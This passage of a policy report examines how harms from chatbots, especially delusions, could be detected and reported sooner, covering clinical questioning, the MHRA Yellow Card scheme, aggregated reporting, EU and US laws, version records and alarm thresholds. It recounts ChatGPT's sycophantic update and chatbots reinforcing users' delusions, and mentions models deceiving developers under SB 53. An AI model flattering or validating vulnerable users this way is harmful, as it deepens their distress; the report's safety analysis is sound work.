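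Østergaard published his warning about delusions in August 2023, some 20 months before the Reddit thread, so the delay did not come from a failure to foresee the harm. But few doctors were asking patients about chatbots, and a doctor who did hear of a case had nowhere obvious to report it.

### Asking about chatbots in the clinic

Au Yeung and colleagues propose that psychiatrists take a "technological history". The psychiatrist would ask which chatbots the patient uses, whether by text or voice, for how long and at what time of night. The psychiatrist would also ask what the conversations are about, whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it is conscious, whether its answers have changed any important belief or decision, and what happened when the patient stopped using it for a while. The history would also include a request to see transcripts.

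Two of these questions would help with weaknesses in the published cases. If the doctor records when the patient began losing sleep and when the late-night conversations began, later readers will have a better chance of telling which came first. The question about stopping is an informal dechallenge, but a patient who stopped because they were already recovering would give the same answer as one whom stopping had helped.

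Doctors need an agreed case definition so that the answers can be compared between hospitals. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest developing one through a Delphi process, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, seeing the group's answers between rounds. They want people who have been through such episodes to take part, along with psychiatrists and AI researchers.

Routine questions would shorten the time from first harm to first record, which was the longest delay for delusions. Before GPT-4o, Vanderbilt's clinicians recorded about one case every four months. At that rate, one hospital would need a year to collect three cases, the minimum that Evans and colleagues set for a drug signal. Ten similar hospitals pooling their cases would need about five weeks. Doctors might therefore have had a signal by early 2024, over a year before the thread. Three cases would have justified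 only a closer look, but nobody was investigating at the time.

The evidence that asking works is indirect, and the clearest example is still Widukind Lenz's questions about thalidomide. Chatbot use is coming up in consultations more often. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) describes a British survey in which 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists reported a 49% rise in a year in the number of patients using AI for support. No hospital appears to have tested whether a standard question finds cases that doctors would otherwise miss.

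Asking patients about chatbot use takes a few minutes per assessment and produces a lot of irrelevant answers, because many patients use chatbots harmlessly. It also misses people who never see a psychiatrist. Micky Small's story, for example, mentions no hospital.

### Somewhere to send a report

Britain already has a public channel that comes close to what is needed. The Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), accepts reports from anyone about medicines, vaccines, blood products and medical devices, including software and AI. But ChatGPT isn't a medical device. According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify if its developer makes no medical claims for it.

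The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* classifies a product as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does something more complicated than, say, storing text or showing a fixed video. Any chatbot that generates its replies with AI meets the second condition. Whether it has a medical purpose depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. An app that helps with poor sleep "only for well-being" has no medical purpose, but the same app would have one if its maker claimed it could prevent depression.

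The guidance also allows officials to infer a product's purpose from how people actually use it. If doctors regularly recommend a "well-being" app to patients with moderate depression, its maker should either register it as a device or stop that use. This could support an argument that a chatbot on which millions of people rely for mental health support has acquired a medical purpose, although the 2023 position suggests otherwise and the argument would be harder to apply to a product people also use to write computer code.

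Whether a company must report a chatbot's harmful reply depends on whether the product counts as a medical device. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had stronger duties to report serious incidents, and the MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) gives therapy chatbots that enable delusions as an example of the danger. No such duty applies if ChatGPT generates the same reply. *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) covers a health version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had held back from Britain and the EU, so the duty could apply to one of the company's products and not the other. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* reports that the agency wants to hear about errors by AI tools in clinical practice, such as software that summarises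 appointments. A GP whose note-taking software invents a symptom should therefore send in a Yellow Card, but one whose patient became deluded while talking to ChatGPT has no clear place to report it.

The scheme need not be limited to medical products. It also takes reports about e-cigarettes, which most people buy as consumer goods. This suggests that the MHRA could adapt it to AI-related mental health harms, as Au Yeung and colleagues want.

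But a form is of little use if people don't fill it in. In *Digital Mental Health Technology*, Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025) examined a question the MHRA wanted answered, whether users of mental health apps would report harm. They held 24 focus groups with adults and six with teenagers, and interviewed 30 professionals such as nurses, therapists and social workers. Most users said that even if they noticed harm, they would delete the app rather than report it. They didn't know how to report it, doubted that it would change anything, or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. They were more willing to report harm if a professional had recommended the app, because they could tell that person.

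Nobody in the groups thought of the Yellow Card unprompted, and in an earlier survey only 14% of the public said they knew even a little about it. When the researchers showed people the website, almost all were impressed, but they wanted to report from inside the app. People who send a Yellow Card don't get treatment or compensation for it, so Humphreys and colleagues compare sending one to giving blood.

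Focus groups show what people say they would do, and these discussed mental health apps rather than general chatbots. Participants thought it would be very hard to recognise harm in themselves, and it is probably harder still during a delusion. A channel for reporting harm from chatbots would therefore have to be easy for relatives to find, and they won't see a button inside the user's own account.

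Britain's plans don't yet fill this gap. In September 2026 an independent commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices and a public way to look up incidents involving them, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026). The government has not yet responded. The MHRA's *Patient safety essay competition* (2026) asks medical and pharmacy students how to improve the reporting of AI-related harm. Both these recommendations and the competition cover only medical devices.

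### Adding reports together

An agency can collect reports without learning from them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Dai, Raji and colleagues write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that they know of no enforcement or legislation that grew out of these complaints, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. Dai and colleagues blame the system's design, which settles complaints one at a time.

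Under their alternative, first proposed in 2025, people affected by one particular AI system report their experiences. Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to see how the system behaves, and states in advance which patterns will lead to action and what the action will be. For example, if reports showed a pattern of dangerous flattery from ChatGPT, OpenAI might restore the previous model. The main difference from the incident databases is that every report is tied to one system.

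The best evidence comes from vaccines. When doctors began to describe inflammation of the heart after COVID-19 vaccination, it looked like a risk for everyone. Researchers later analysed the national reporting system and found that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that the system's staff could have found this sooner by breaking reports down by age and sex from the start. The same approach might reveal whether delusions linked to chatbots cluster among people who use voice or those with a long stored history.

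Dai and colleagues also compare two sets of complaints about ChatGPT from spring 2025. Users on X mocked an update that made it sycophantic, and OpenAI reversed the update in about a week. Reddit accounts of delusions brought no such quick response. The researchers suspect that likes and reposts on X roughly showed how many people had noticed the same fault, whereas Reddit threads and magazine features told individual stories. That may have contributed, but, as they concede, a simpler explanation is that OpenAI could fix the update by restoring an older version. Doing so would not have cured the delusions, some of which had been developing for weeks before the update.

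Aggregation would mainly shorten the intervals after the first post. Posts can be informative even when they aren't complaints. Dai and others found that posts on the ChatGPT subreddit about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and that someone watching at the time could have seen the increase. The increase doesn't show harm, but with that information psychiatrists would have known a year earlier which use of the product to ask about.

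Who runs such a scheme matters a great deal. A company can match reports to its own updates and change the product the same day, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outside body can bring in the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what people report. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The nearest they describe is a hospital system that collected clinicians' feedback on note-taking software, a much smaller and more specialized group than a hundred million members of the public and their relatives.

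### What the law requires

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues) advised the state's governor that AI needed a system for reporting harm after release. It said existing agencies could deal with many of the problems such a system uncovered. The laws that followed are much narrower than the report's proposal.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Would a chatbot-linked psychosis count? |
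|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Originally due in August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay its high-risk rules until late 2027 | Death, serious harm to health or certain other harms involving a high-risk AI system | Usually not, because a general chatbot isn't a high-risk system |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | No |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | Each year, a count of the times a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Only if the user also expressed suicidal thoughts |
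| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same incidents as SB 53 | No |

The Danish student's case is a useful test because being hospitalised with mania and delusions is arguably serious harm to a person's health. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the deadlines in Article 73: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. But the article applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate article requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Of all these laws, that one fits the case most closely, but a report would still depend on the company knowing about the student and accepting that its model had probably played a part.

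California's SB 53 covers four kinds of incident: someone gains access to a model's inner workings and people are hurt, a catastrophic risk comes about, a developer loses control of a model and people are hurt, or a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A chatbot telling a student that he belongs to a secret movement fits none of these. It would also have fallen below the threshold New York's legislators first set, which was at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before they adopted California's definition.

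SB 243 comes closest to the subject. It covers companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that ChatGPT may be one, and has companies report how many referrals they make. Small's weeks of waiting for a soulmate would not add to that count. The count will also be hard to interpret, because a rise from one year to the next could mean that users are in more distress or that the software has become better at detecting it.

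Even a law that covered delusions would not shorten the longest interval, because a 15-day deadline starts when the company learns of the incident, and the student's doctors had no duty to report it to OpenAI. Compulsory reporting works for self-driving cars in California because a company knows when its car has hit something. To find psychosis at the same rate, an AI company would have to search its users' private conversations for signs of illness.

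A more useful law might require companies to accept reports from doctors and relatives, count them, and send the totals to a regulator. This would need no new surveillance. The state attorneys general asked for something similar in December 2025.

### Version records and logs

Outsiders couldn't test the support group's suspicion about ChatGPT's memory update, partly because they usually can't tell which version of a chatbot a person was using. A public, dated record of every change to the model, its memory and its standing instructions would let a researcher match a report to a version. Such a record would cost a company little and wouldn't expose any user's conversations.

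The record would be even more useful if it showed which users got a change first. Suppose a company gives a new version to half its users on 1 May and to the rest on 15 May. If the version causes harm, reports from the first half should rise two weeks before reports from the second. A newspaper story would raise reports from both halves at once. Comparing the two groups is one of the few practical ways to tell a real increase in harm from extra reporting prompted by publicity. Companies already release many changes in stages.

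Investigators could learn more from conversation logs, but keeping them would put users' privacy at greater risk. Au Yeung and colleagues compare secure conversation records to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators open after a crash. Unlike a flight recorder, though, these records can contain a person's private thoughts about suicide. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough to protect people, since others can sometimes work out who they are. A company could reduce the risk by preserving a log only when the user asks, or when the family asks after a death. This would miss cases that nobody reports, but it would keep evidence from disappearing while a doctor or court decides whether to look at it.

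Companies can't rely on automatic monitoring in place of reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were technical faults, which are presumably easier to detect automatically than a user's slow loss of contact with reality.

### The price of an earlier alarm

Any system for detecting harm needs a threshold, and a lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Suppose a regulator receives an average of 10 reports a week linking one chatbot to delusions, and every link is a coincidence. Then a harmful update raises the average to 15. The regulator investigates whenever a week's total reaches $T$.

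If the reports arrive independently, the chance of reaching the threshold in a week with average $\lambda$ is

$$P(X \ge T) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

Multiplying the weekly probability of an alarm at $\lambda = 10$ by 52 gives the expected number of false alarms in a year. Dividing 1 by the weekly probability at $\lambda = 15$ gives the average number of weeks before the regulator notices the update.

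| Threshold | False alarms per year | Average wait after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 15 reports | 4.3 | 1.9 weeks |
| 18 reports | 0.7 | 4.0 weeks |
| 20 reports | 0.2 | 8.0 weeks |

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 15 saves about six weeks, or 30 reports at five extra reports a week. If 94% of cases go unreported, as in the typical drug study, those 30 would represent about 500 people. Four needless investigations a year seem worth it for that. But a regulator that watched 20 products for 10 harms each would have about 870 false alarms a year instead of 36, and its staff might well stop taking them seriously. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same strain inside companies, where people have to check automated alerts.

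Publicity alone could push the weekly total past any threshold in the table. A single television programme could raise it to 40 without any change in the chatbot.

A false alarm does little harm if it only leads an analyst to spend a day reading the reports. But if the company responds by removing a feature overnight, it may hurt people who were doing well, as may have happened when Luka removed Replika's erotic role-play. Similarly, a chatbot that ends every conversation about hearing voices or despair would fail patients like those in the Danish records who seemed to benefit from using one.

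Early warnings can also change how people see themselves. Participants in the MHRA's focus groups worried that a list of possible harms might lead some users to believe they had them, though more participants favoured disclosure than opposed it. A hasty public warning about "AI psychosis" could also make users less willing to tell a doctor how attached they are to a chatbot, and so lengthen the delay before evidence of harm is accepted.

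These objections apply much more strongly to acting early than to investigating early. A regulator could start reading reports when they reach 15 a week, ask the company for version dates and a sample of consenting users' logs if the rise continued, and demand a change to the product only once that evidence had ruled out a news story as the cause. Reversing a suspect update, if the company can do it in an afternoon, requires less proof than imposing a permanent restriction, because the company can restore the update if the alarm turns out to be false.
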